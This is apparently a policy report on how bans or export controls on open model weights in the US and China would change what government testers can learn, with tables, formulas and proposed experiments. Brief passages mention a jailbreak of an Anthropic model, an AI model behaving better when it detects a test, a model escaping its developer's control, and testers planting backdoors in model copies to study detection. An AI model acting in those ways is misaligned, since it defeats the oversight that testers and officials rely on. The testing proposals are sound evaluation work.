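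Some in Washington also worry more about American companies than Chinese ones. Kyle Chan of Brookings told Axios that the administration seemed more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly than of Chinese competition. By 24 July, Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) interpreted the administration's comments as an attempt to preserve open development while taking a hard line on China.

Governments have mostly restricted hosted services. In July the Atlantic Council listed several measures against DeepSeek: some US agencies and Australia barred its app from official devices, Italy blocked it from processing Italians' data, and a German regulator asked Apple and Google to remove it. Each government objected to the app sending users' text to China. A downloaded model doesn't send any data, so none of these measures affected the weights. In September, American agencies publicly accused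 six Chinese companies of distillation, but this did not prevent anyone from using their models. By early December, the administration had not announced a general ban on Chinese weights.

### Would testers keep access to Chinese weights?

Government testers and outside researchers would probably keep access under most of the measures discussed, but outside researchers would have less protection.

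| Measure | CAISI | Outside researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on apps on official devices | Keeps the weights | Keep the weights |
| Official warning | Keeps the weights | Keep the weights, though some employers may forbid them |
| Purchasing rules | Needs an exemption if the rules cover agencies' own use | Mostly unaffected, unless the rules reach contractors and grants |
| Entity List | Has kept the weights so far | Have kept the weights so far |
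| Conditions on hosting | May need its own computers or an exemption | May find nowhere to run large models |
| General ban | Needs an exemption | Need an exemption that names them |

Placing a foreign developer on the Entity List does not necessarily prevent Americans from testing its open-weight models. The Commerce Department listed Z.ai in January 2025, but CAISI, which is part of the department, downloaded and tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in 2026. Hugging Face's staff also used the model to study an attack. Axios describes listing a company as effectively cutting off American access without a licence, but the list mainly controls what Americans supply to the company, and downloading a public file does not supply it with anything.

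The hosting order might do more damage than its wording suggests, because no company can guarantee that a model contains no backdoor. Cautious cloud companies would probably stop hosting Chinese models, and Hugging Face might have to ask whether storing the files counted as hosting. Even CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on cloud servers, and a university could then be allowed to study a model as large as Kimi K3 but unable to afford a machine to run it on.

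Congress has written suitable exemptions before. When it banned TikTok from government devices in 2022, it allowed exceptions for law enforcement, national security and security research. A similar clause would protect CAISI, but if it covered only government agencies, it would leave out university laboratories and security firms such as Irregular, whose tests of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 gave officials results to compare with their own.

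Supporters of restrictions also have a reason to protect government testing. CNAS (2026) argued for restrictions in August, citing five CAISI reports on Chinese models since January 2025 that found weak safeguards, security flaws and a bias towards the Chinese Communist Party. Most of that evidence came from models whose weights CAISI could download. A ban without an exemption for testing would prevent officials from checking whether the next model had the same problems.

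Under a ban, officials would also learn less about who was using Chinese models. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* points out that regulators have trouble seeing which model a company runs on its own machines, and that companies blend Chinese models with their own data until the models' origin is unclear. Anysphere could acknowledge using a Moonshot model because that was legal, but a ban would have given it a reason to keep quiet.

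### Is China likely to stop publishing?

From June 2026, China's commerce ministry held private talks about limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models. The ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, according to a Reuters report cited by CNAS (2026). The options went as far as barring public release. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* described a range from simple registration for basic tools to keeping the best future models inside China, and noted that the government had made no decision at that stage.

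The Chinese government has long insisted on both development and security, but Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, argues that it has not yet decided how to balance them for open models. Xi Jinping, China's leader, called for more "open source and openness" on 17 July, but Webster does not think this settled the matter. Xi set out four views on AI, and the second called for security and control.

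Webster argues that Beijing could have stopped the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3, so it presumably did not consider any of them an unacceptable risk. Beijing also gained from their release. Open models have put Chinese technology into companies' daily work around the world, brought start-ups attention from investors and recruits, and challenged American firms' high prices. They also help with the shortage of chips, since a developer that gives its model away can let others supply the computers to run it. If Webster is right, American chip controls, by contributing to that shortage, may have unintentionally given US officials more Chinese weights to study.

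He also considers what could change Beijing's mind. He doubts that officials fear dissidents with private copies, because the most capable models can require millions of dollars' worth of hardware and Chinese internet platforms check users' identities. He finds it much more plausible that a model could become too useful for hacking Chinese targets. *China weighs open-weight AI's security risks against national tech innovation strategy* (Shen, 2026) quotes Mark Witzke, a researcher at the University of California San Diego, who similarly thinks China may decide, as the United States did, that some models are too dangerous to release.

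Companies may also stop publishing weights without being ordered to. The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* cites an April observation that some Chinese laboratories had begun keeping their newest weights private because they could not keep paying for expensive training and giving away the result. State support has helped sustain open models, but *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) warns that this support is not guaranteed to last.

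### What do the October 2026 rules cover?

On 16 October, China's commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* describes the draft as a potential shift in Beijing's longtime support for open-weight models. The draft could become such a shift, but it would place fairly light restrictions on publication.

Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) reports that China's draft export controls restrict exports of models with more than 2 trillion parameters. Kimi K3 exceeds that limit, with 2.8 trillion, but models that companies have already published are exempt. Companies that want to publish later models above the limit can get automatic licences. 谢 and 黄 (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, quote the Commerce Ministry's promise that these companies will basically be able to export as soon as they file.

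| How the model reaches foreigners | Treatment in the draft | What American officials could study |
|---|---|---|
| Already published | Exempt | The weights |
| Newly published, above the limit | Automatic licence | The weights, while Beijing keeps granting licences |
| Website, app or API (a paid connection for software) | Outside the controls | Answers only |
| Installed for a customer abroad | Licence needed, automatic in some low-risk cases | Nothing without the customer's help |

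The draft's rules on hacking pose the larger risk to American visibility. They would ban exports of technology for generating and altering malicious code with AI, and restrict exports of technology for finding security flaws. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) noted that the proposal arrived when anyone could already download a model with strong hacking abilities. If Beijing decided that a general-purpose model like GLM-5.3's successor counted as banned technology, an automatic licence would presumably be unavailable. Americans would then lose access to the weights of the models whose hacking abilities CAISI most wants to measure.

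Companies already have to register some exports while China's commerce and science ministries work on the final rules. The ministries' announcement, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), requires a company to report the recipient, the country, the technology and its purpose, and the expected price before it transfers or licenses a listed technology abroad. So Beijing is building its own source of information about Chinese models, and it has no duty to share that information with Washington. The public could comment on the draft rules until 15 November, and no final version had appeared in the news by early December.

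A partial closure could mislead American officials more than a complete one, because if China published nothing, they would know they lacked information. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* argues that Beijing is moving towards different rules for different levels of model. Suppose the best Chinese model is four months behind the best American one, and Beijing holds it back for six months before allowing its release. CAISI would test the public weights and find a gap of ten months, but it could not tell from the weights alone whether Chinese developers had slowed down or had started withholding their best models.

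### What could officials use instead of weights?

Several other sources would remain, but each answers a narrower question than a downloaded model does.

| Source | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign hosted services | What the product does when someone asks | How the model works inside, or what it does without the company's filters |
| Technical papers | Design, training methods and the developer's own scores | Whether the scores are true, or what the developer left out |
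| Computing and chip records | Roughly how large a model a company could train | What it trained, or what the model can do |
| Intelligence | Plans and unreleased models | Results that outsiders can repeat |
| Talks between governments | Official policy, and accidents a government chooses to report | Whether the other side is telling the truth |

Hosted services are the closest substitute for open weights. CAISI and UK AISI tested Kimi K3's hacking ability within a week of its launch, before Moonshot had published the weights, and the Chinese draft would leave such services open to foreigners. But the company running the service sees every question. Officials who asked a Chinese service how to make a biological weapon would show the company which dangers they were checking for, and would soon expose their secret tests.

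The company can also change the model without telling anyone, and small changes are hard to detect from outside. If a model solved 40 of 100 tasks one month and 30 the next, the standard error of the difference would be about 6.7 percentage points. The 10-point drop is only 1.5 times that, so chance could easily explain it.

Papers such as Moonshot's report on Kimi K2.5 provide some information that the weights don't. But developers write these papers partly to attract attention to a model people can download. If the downloads stop, the papers may become less detailed, and officials could repeat the published scores only through the company's own service.

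A new American rule could make chip records more informative. The Commerce Department released it on 16 November to address what CNAS calls remote access, in which Chinese companies rent time on chips in other countries. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (2026), companies now need licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Officials should learn from the licence applications where some of that computing takes place.

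From such records officials could estimate the largest model a company was able to train. The number of operations is

C = n × r × u × t,

where n is the number of chips, r is the number of operations each can do per second, u is the fraction of that speed achieved in practice and t is the time in seconds. With 10,000 chips, 10^15 operations per second, 40% utilisation and 60 days, C is about 2 × 10^25. By the rule of thumb C ≈ 6ND, that is enough to train a model that uses 100 billion weights per token on about 35 trillion tokens. But the company might have used the chips for many small experiments, or to answer customers' questions. Two models with the same C can also differ greatly in ability, since C does not depend on the quality of the data.

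The rule could also reduce what officials learn from other sources. A company that cannot get computing power abroad may train in China, where American licences produce no records, or on smuggled chips. It may also release models less often. The Business Times reports (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026) that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all foreign computing power. Officials would then wait longer for each new set of weights, although slower development would also mean there was less for them to learn.

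Only intelligence work is likely to reveal a model that a foreign government keeps secret. In *Our position on open-weights models*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), opposes protectionist bans on open weights and says his main fear is that an authoritarian government will build models more powerful than America's. He considers it "irrelevant" to that danger whether the models are published. Published weights would not reveal a secret model, so no restriction on them would reduce this part of American visibility. It is also the part that outsiders can least evaluate, because agencies can rarely show their evidence.

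Published weights can still make intelligence more useful. An agency that obtained a description of a secret Chinese model could judge whether the claimed abilities were plausible by comparing it with the same laboratory's public models. Such judgments would become harder each year after the laboratory stopped publishing weights.

Talks have produced channels but little information so far. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that in September the United States and China set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Such a channel could carry an urgent warning, such as that a model had escaped its developer's control, which nobody could learn in time from a weights file. China also launched the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai in July, according to Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026). Beijing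 has promised easier technology exports between its members, so countries outside it may see less.

Neither forum gives American officials a way to check what China tells them. When the US government accused Moonshot of distilling American models, China's commerce ministry denied it and said that developers in both countries commonly use distillation, according to CSET's translation, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. Officials who doubt the denial can examine Kimi K3 themselves because Moonshot published it. If the next accusation concerns a model that never leaves China, they will have to weigh the ministry's statements against intelligence they probably can't publish.

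## Which restrictions would cost the most information, and how could the loss be measured?

Officials would lose the most information if they could no longer get foreign weights, either because Beijing stopped Chinese companies from publishing them or because Washington banned the use of Chinese models without exempting testers. They would lose less from a ban on publishing American weights, and could recover most of that loss by requiring developers to admit inspectors. This ranking depends on who publishes the leading open models and how far American law reaches. Nobody has measured the losses, since the United States has never enforced any of these restrictions against open weights in general. Researchers could measure some of the losses without waiting for a restriction.

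### Whom does each restriction bind?

Four of the restrictions in this table come from NTIA's *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*, part of its 2024 study. The limits on hosting and use come from the 2026 debate.

| Restriction | Whom it binds | What officials could lose | What they could gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on release | American developers | New American weights, and outside research on them | Logs, if users move to hosted services |
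| Licence | Developers who want to publish, or firms that want the weights | Outside research on models without a licence | An application for each model, or a list of who holds copies |
| Staged release | American developers | Time, because the weights arrive later | Evidence from the early stages |
| Export control | Anyone who gives a foreigner the weights, or perhaps access | Results from allied testers and foreign researchers | Records of who receives the weights |
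| Limit on hosting | Model libraries and cloud companies | Download counts, declared base models and request logs | Very little |
| Ban on use | People and companies in the United States | Foreign weights, unless testers are exempt, and honest answers about what companies run | Very little |

Licensing gives the government information by design, because applicants have to tell an agency something about their models. NTIA also describes rules on who may run a model and who may fine-tune it. An agency that enforced such rules would know who held the weights, which nobody knows for an open model. But if the agency were slow or strict, the licensing requirement could have the same effect as a ban.

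An export control on open weights would work much like a ban on release, since foreigners can use a public download page as easily as Americans can. Developers would have to check who their customers were, which would end open access but do little about misuse in the United States, according to Just Security, an online journal on national security law. The checks would give officials a list of the original recipients, but a recipient could still pass the weights on.

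Limits on hosting are harder to assess because their effect depends on enforcement. In *Where the Weight Lies*, Meyers (2026) asks whether a government could implement a ban on open weights. Khawam thinks export controls can still work after publication if they apply at the right chokepoints. For a model as large as Kimi K3, the best chokepoint is probably the data centre, because few people own enough chips to run it. There may be no chokepoint for a small model that runs on a laptop.

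Officials can observe a model's use through Hugging Face's public records and cloud companies' logs, and they could also restrict the model through these companies. If the government forced Hugging Face to remove a model, people could still share copies over BitTorrent, and officials would lose the public record. Officials would do better to leave the page up and limit commercial hosting, though they would lose some cloud logs.

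A ban on use could indirectly reduce what officials learn about AI systems, even if testers were exempt. Brookings warns that bans on Chinese models invite retaliation. If China retaliated by halting the publication of new models, the exemption would not help testers study them. *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) recommends compulsory safety testing instead of a ban.

Few people openly support a general ban on open-weight models. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that both companies want regulators to focus on specific risks and misuse. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* says that some people in the Trump administration dislike open weights because of China but have not explicitly asked for a full ban.

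The scope of a restriction matters as much as its legal form. A ban on releasing models trained with more than 10^26 operations would probably affect few American open models today, while a ban that also covered small models could stop most university research on new ones. A ban might also fail in court. Some commenters on the NTIA study argued that the First Amendment protects publishing weights, as it has protected some software, although legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein disputes that there is any general right to publish weights. According to NTIA, compulsory disclosure could also face First Amendment challenges, so officials can't assume inspection powers would survive if a court struck down a ban.

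### How much would staged release cost?

NTIA explains that staged release leaves time for safety research and for risks to appear before more people get access. It notes that substantial research on a model's social effects usually takes weeks or months, and sometimes years. Hugging Face (2024) gave NTIA three earlier examples of models that developers chose to release in stages: OpenAI's GPT-2, Meta's LLaMA and Stability AI's Stable Diffusion. LLaMA's staged release failed when someone posted the weights online about a week after Meta gave them to approved researchers in February 2023.

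A commenter quoted by NTIA proposed that developers first offer a model in a secured form and publish the weights only if no substantial harm appears over a sufficient period. Moonshot and Z.ai voluntarily did something similar in 2026, though Moonshot planned to wait only 11 days before publishing Kimi K3's weights and Z.ai waited only 14 days for GLM-5.3.

The amount of information lost when a release is delayed depends on how long the delay lasts and who has access to the weights during it. Suppose a model remains among the leading ones for 12 months. If the public has to wait three months for the weights, outside researchers can study them for 75% of that period, but if the wait is nine months, they have only 25%. Officials who receive the weights on the first day lose no study time and have a head start over criminals. If they have to wait with everyone else, they can't do a full test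 until shortly before the public gets the weights or afterwards.

*Beyond the Binary* proposes that a risk assessment determine how open a model may be. It also finds no commonly adopted standard for deciding when developers should publish advanced models, so a government that wanted such a system would have to write one. The assessments could be a good source of information if developers had to give officials the evidence behind them.

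### The export rule of 2025

The United States has controlled exports of model weights once, and it deliberately left out open models. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* describes controls on chips and a new control on weights for "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models".

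According to *The Parting Blow*, a summary by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, a company needed a licence to export the weights of a closed model trained with at least 10^26 operations. BIS would normally approve licences for 18 listed countries, including the United States and close allies such as Britain and Japan, and normally refuse them for everywhere else. Published weights were exempt because American export regulations don't cover published technology.

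The exemption also affected closed models. The rule did not control any model trained with fewer operations than the most advanced published one. The threshold was therefore

T = max(10^26, C),

where C is the number of operations used to train the most advanced open model. If someone published a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, a closed model trained with 1.5 × 10^26 would no longer need a licence. A private model built on an open one was also exempt unless the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25% of C, whichever was higher. In this example the limit would be 5 × 10^25.

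BIS would have needed a good estimate of C to apply the rule, even if the most advanced open model was Chinese. Developers could classify their own models using BIS guidance, rely on technical opinions from the US AI Safety Institute and the Energy Department, or ask BIS to decide. From requests to BIS, officials would have learned about closed models they might not otherwise have heard of, without losing any open weights. The rule also covered closed weights produced abroad in data centres that used controlled chips, so some of those requests might have come from foreign developers.

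The rule gave developers a reason to publish, since published weights needed no licence. That reason was probably weak for a company that had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and hoped to sell access to it.

None of this happened, because on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the Diffusion Rule and not enforce it in the meantime. A year later the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, concluded in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the announcement was itself a rule, so Commerce should have submitted it to Congress before it took effect. The law firm Pillsbury told companies in May 2026 that the Diffusion Rule was still legally in force and that they should continue to check exports of model weights against it.

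Six months later, in November, a rule on remote access to chips formally reversed the Diffusion Rule, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Federal Register Watch* (2026). Gayed (2026), in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, also describes a formal repeal. A complete repeal would also have ended the control on weights. The government never enforced that control, so there is no useful evidence on what it would have revealed or whether developers would have avoided it.

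### The directive of June 2026

In June 2026, Commerce Secretary Lutnick imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. His letter to the company required a licence before any foreign person, anywhere in the world, could have access to them, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) records that the letter arrived at 5:21 pm on 12 June and gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic couldn't check each user's nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone.

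Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a jailbreak of Fable 5. The company had seen a demonstration in which the jailbreak found a few minor, known flaws, and said other public models could find them without one. It had an obvious interest in playing down the problem. Anthropic had tested Fable's safeguards with the American government and UK AISI before launch, so officials already knew a good deal about the model when they restricted it.

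The letter was legally unusual. *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (Egan, 2026), by a former State Department legal adviser, describes the controls as "unprecedented". Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that BIS had issued three opinions, in 2009, 2011 and 2014, that remote access to cloud software was not an export if no code or technology was transferred. Congress was also considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that legislators thought BIS lacked it. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive.

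On 26 June, Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the restriction on Mythos 5. He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on procedures for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the option of restoring the controls.

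The government therefore gained a promise of information about misuse, the area where open weights reveal least. It could get that promise because Anthropic controlled access to its models and wanted to sell them again. The same letter would have achieved much less against a company that had already published its weights, because the company could not have turned off the copies. A letter sent before publication might have worked as a release ban on one company, though a court might have objected.

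The directive also shows how a broad export control can cut off friendly testers. As worded, it covered the British staff of UK AISI, who later discovered the unauthorised attacks on real people and organisations when they tested Mythos 5 in July. If the controls had stayed in force without an exemption for UK AISI, American officials might have lost those findings too.

### Ten invented models

A simplified example with ten leading models helps to compare the restrictions. Two of the models are American and open, four are foreign and open, and four are American and closed. In this example, officials can inspect the weights of every open model and of no closed one.

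| What happens | Weights officials can inspect | Weights outside researchers can inspect |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 6 | 6 |
| US ban on release | 4 | 4 |
| The same ban, with confidential government access to the two restricted models | 6 | 4 |
| The same ban, but one restricted developer moves abroad and publishes there | 5 | 5 |
| US ban on using foreign models, with no exemptions | 2 | 2 |
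| The same ban, with an exemption for government testers | 6 | 2 |
| Foreign developers stop publishing | 2 | 2 |
| US ban on release, and foreign developers stop publishing | 0 | 0 |

Officials can inspect five sets of weights in the relocation case, compared with four under the basic ban. But that count leaves out the records and early access they could lose if American disclosure duties no longer applied to the developer that moved.

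Congress could also let officials inspect all six American models. Officials would then have access to ten sets of weights whether or not release was banned, while outside researchers would have four with the ban and six without it. In this example, the officials' gain comes entirely from the inspection power, and the ban only reduces outsiders' access.

The table describes what happens once new models have replaced the current ones, so a study that ended three months into a release ban could miss most of the loss.

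The count also gives every model equal weight. Suppose officials instead weight each model by how dangerous they think it is, giving American open models 1, foreign open models 2 and American closed models 3. The weights total 22, and officials can initially inspect models worth 10, or 45%. A US release ban reduces this share to 36%, and foreign closure reduces it to 9%. Different weights would change the gap, and a release ban could reduce the share more than foreign closure if the two American open models were the most dangerous of the ten.

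### What should officials count?

Officials need a separate indicator to measure the actual loss of each kind of knowledge. Most of the figures below would be easy to collect, although some exist only inside government.

| What officials want to know | What to count | What could mislead them |
|---|---|---|
| What a model can do | Days from launch to a government report, and subjects it covers | A quick report may be shallow |
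| How it works inside | Leading models whose activations evaluators have studied, or that they have retrained | Researchers may choose small models because they are cheap |
| How the developer made it | Claims about data and computing power that someone outside the company has checked | A long document may contain few claims worth checking |
| Where it came from | Share of products in a trial whose base model officials identify correctly | Real companies may hide a base model better than the trial does |
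| Who uses it | Misuse cases that reach officials with enough detail to act on | Better detection can look like more misuse |
| What developers have not released | Models officials saw before launch, and days of access | A company may show them an early or weaker version |

These are mostly counts of activity, and an agency could write many reports without learning much. A better measure is how accurate officials' beliefs become. Before evaluators receive a model's weights, they could write down how likely they think several claims about it are. They could do so again after studying the weights and compare both sets of estimates with the results of a later, more thorough investigation. Here is an invented case:

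| Claim | Result | Estimate without weights | Estimate with weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model can turn a known browser flaw into an attack | True | 80% | 95% |
| It behaves better when it detects a test | False | 60% | 20% |
| Its developer built it on another company's model | False | 30% | 10% |

The Brier score, which weather forecasters use, is the average of (p − o)², where p is the estimated probability and o is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The evaluators score 0.163 without the weights and 0.018 with them. Three claims are far too few for a study, but a hundred would give officials a reasonable idea of how much the weights improved the estimates. The people who decide whether each claim is true should not know the estimates, because they may favour answers that match.

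### An experiment without a restriction

Officials don't have to restrict anything to find out how much the weights help them. CAISI could plant faults, such as backdoors or a tendency to write insecure code, in copies of an open model. It could then divide its evaluators at random into three groups:

1. The first group can only send questions to the model, like ordinary customers.
2. The second group can also ask for safeguards to be turned off, read the developer's documents and question the people who planted the faults, who play the part of a cooperative company.
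3. The third group gets the weights.

Comparing the first and third groups would show what officials lose if they can test only a public service. The second group's results would show how much of that loss confidential access could recover. Assigning access at random should keep the groups from differing systematically in skill.

If testers without weights find 40% of the faults and testers with weights find 60%, the experiment would need about 95 independent faults per group to have an 80% chance of showing a clear difference. CAISI could spread these over several models. Planted faults might be easier to find than real ones, so faults that evaluators found later in published models would make a useful check.

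### Comparing models before and after publication

Some developers offer a model as a hosted service before publishing its weights, as happened with Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. These releases allow another comparison, in which evaluators would run the same tests on the service and then on the downloaded copy. The information they get only from the copy is roughly what would be lost if the weights were never published.

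A simple before-and-after comparison is unreliable for several reasons. Evaluators get better at testing a model with practice, so a second round would probably reveal more even if nothing else changed. The developer may also alter the model before publishing it, as Z.ai said it was doing with GLM-5.3. Errors in test software can affect the results more than either of these, as Japan's AI Safety Institute found with GLM-5.3.

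Evaluators can deal with most of this by retesting the hosted service on the day they test the weights, using the same software. If both scores have risen equally since the first round, the cause is probably practice or a change in the model. If evaluators find something new only in the downloaded copy, access to the weights is a better explanation. Having different staff test the service and the copy would also help, if the agency had enough people.

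Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 are both Chinese models, and their developers intended from the start to publish the weights, so they had little reason to hide in July what everyone could examine in August. A company that never planned to publish might share less with testers, so these comparisons could underestimate how much information governments would lose under a permanent closure.

### Companies that switch and laws that change

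Researchers can also follow companies that change their policy on weights. Suppose one developer stops publishing while a similar one continues. The effect of the switch is

(S₂ − S₁) − (C₂ − C₁),

where S₁ and S₂ are the disclosure scores of the company that switched, before and after, and C₁ and C₂ are those of the company that did not. The subtraction removes changes that affected both.

A rough estimate can treat Mistral as the company that switched away from open weights and Meta as the one that kept publishing them. Between 2024 and 2025, Mistral's score on the transparency index fell 37 points and Meta's fell 29, a difference of 8 points. With one company on each side and a revised set of questions, that difference could easily be chance, but it is a much more sensible starting point for estimating the effect of the switch than Mistral's full 37-point drop.

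A company's reasons for switching between open and closed weights can distort the result. It may close its weights because the new model was expensive to build or is capable of hacking, and both are also reasons to disclose less about the model. Switches from closed to open would help, because if closure causes secrecy, a company should disclose more about its methods when it publishes its weights. Meta's plan to publish Muse Spark 1.2 after keeping version 1.1 closed would be a good case to follow.

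Researchers can make larger comparisons using laws that take effect at different times. The EU began enforcing its rules for general-purpose models in August 2026, and the main duties under New York's law begin in January 2027. Because these laws require disclosure and do not restrict release, comparing their effects can help measure how well documents replace weights, but not how much information would be lost under a ban. The laws also affect places outside their territory. A company that writes a safety report for California will usually publish it online, where officials in Texas can read it, so Texas is a poor comparison for California.

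China's draft export controls could provide something closer to a test, because they would treat models with more than 2 trillion parameters differently from smaller ones. If Beijing began to delay licences, researchers could compare how quickly developers publish models just above and just below the limit. An unusually large number of models with 1.9 trillion parameters would suggest that developers were avoiding the rule. That would make the comparison unreliable, because the group below the limit would include models that developers would otherwise have made larger.

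The two American export measures are less useful for measuring the loss. DeepSeek published R1 in the same month that BIS issued the Diffusion Rule, so any change in what American developers published that spring could have been a response to R1. The controls on Anthropic lasted only 18 days, and during that period OpenAI, the obvious comparison, limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

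### What would each side expect to see?

People on each side of the debate have made claims specific enough to test:

| Measurement | Opponents of restriction expect | Supporters expect | Main confounder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults found with and without weights | Many serious faults appear only with weights | Confidential access finds nearly as many | Differences in skill and time |
| Faults found by outsiders after publication | Outsiders find many that official testers missed | Outsiders add few that matter to officials | Popular models get more attention |
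| Where developers work after a release ban | Some move abroad and publish there | Most stay and keep their weights private | Taxes, chips and visas also affect moves |
| Misuse reports after a release ban | Little change, or fewer, as users move to private copies | More, as users move to services with logs | Providers may improve their detection |
| Research on new models | A sharp fall outside companies and government | A smaller fall, as vetted researchers get access | Research funding may change too |

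The measure in the second row tests what the signatories of the industry letter on Microsoft's website expect. Supporting their expectation would require not just counting papers but checking whether the researchers found faults that CAISI had missed and whether officials then used the findings.

The timing of a restriction complicates the measurement in every row. Governments are most likely to restrict models just after a jump in dangerous abilities, when they are also likely to hire more testers and press companies for information. Officials might then know more after a ban than before it, even if the ban itself reduced what they could learn. A new administration might also lift a ban and cut CAISI's budget in the same year, and it would then look as if openness had made officials less informed.

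Random assignment within a testing agency avoids this problem, but it can't show whether developers would emigrate or criminals would switch services. Only a real restriction could show that. If Congress passed one, it could apply the restriction to different groups of models several months apart, choosing the order at random among models of similar risk. The results would still be uncertain because there are so few leading developers, and officials would reasonably refuse to leave a dangerous model until last.

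Secrecy also makes the loss hard to measure, because outside researchers can count published reports but can't see what the NSA learns in its classified reviews. If a restriction moved testing from CAISI to the NSA, it could look to outsiders like a complete loss of information even if officials learned as much as before. GAO could compare what officials learned before and after the restriction for Congress if it had access to the classified results, and it could publish the totals without the details.

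Before a restriction begins, researchers would also have to save some of the evidence, such as download counts and hosted models' answers, because they may not be able to reconstruct it later.
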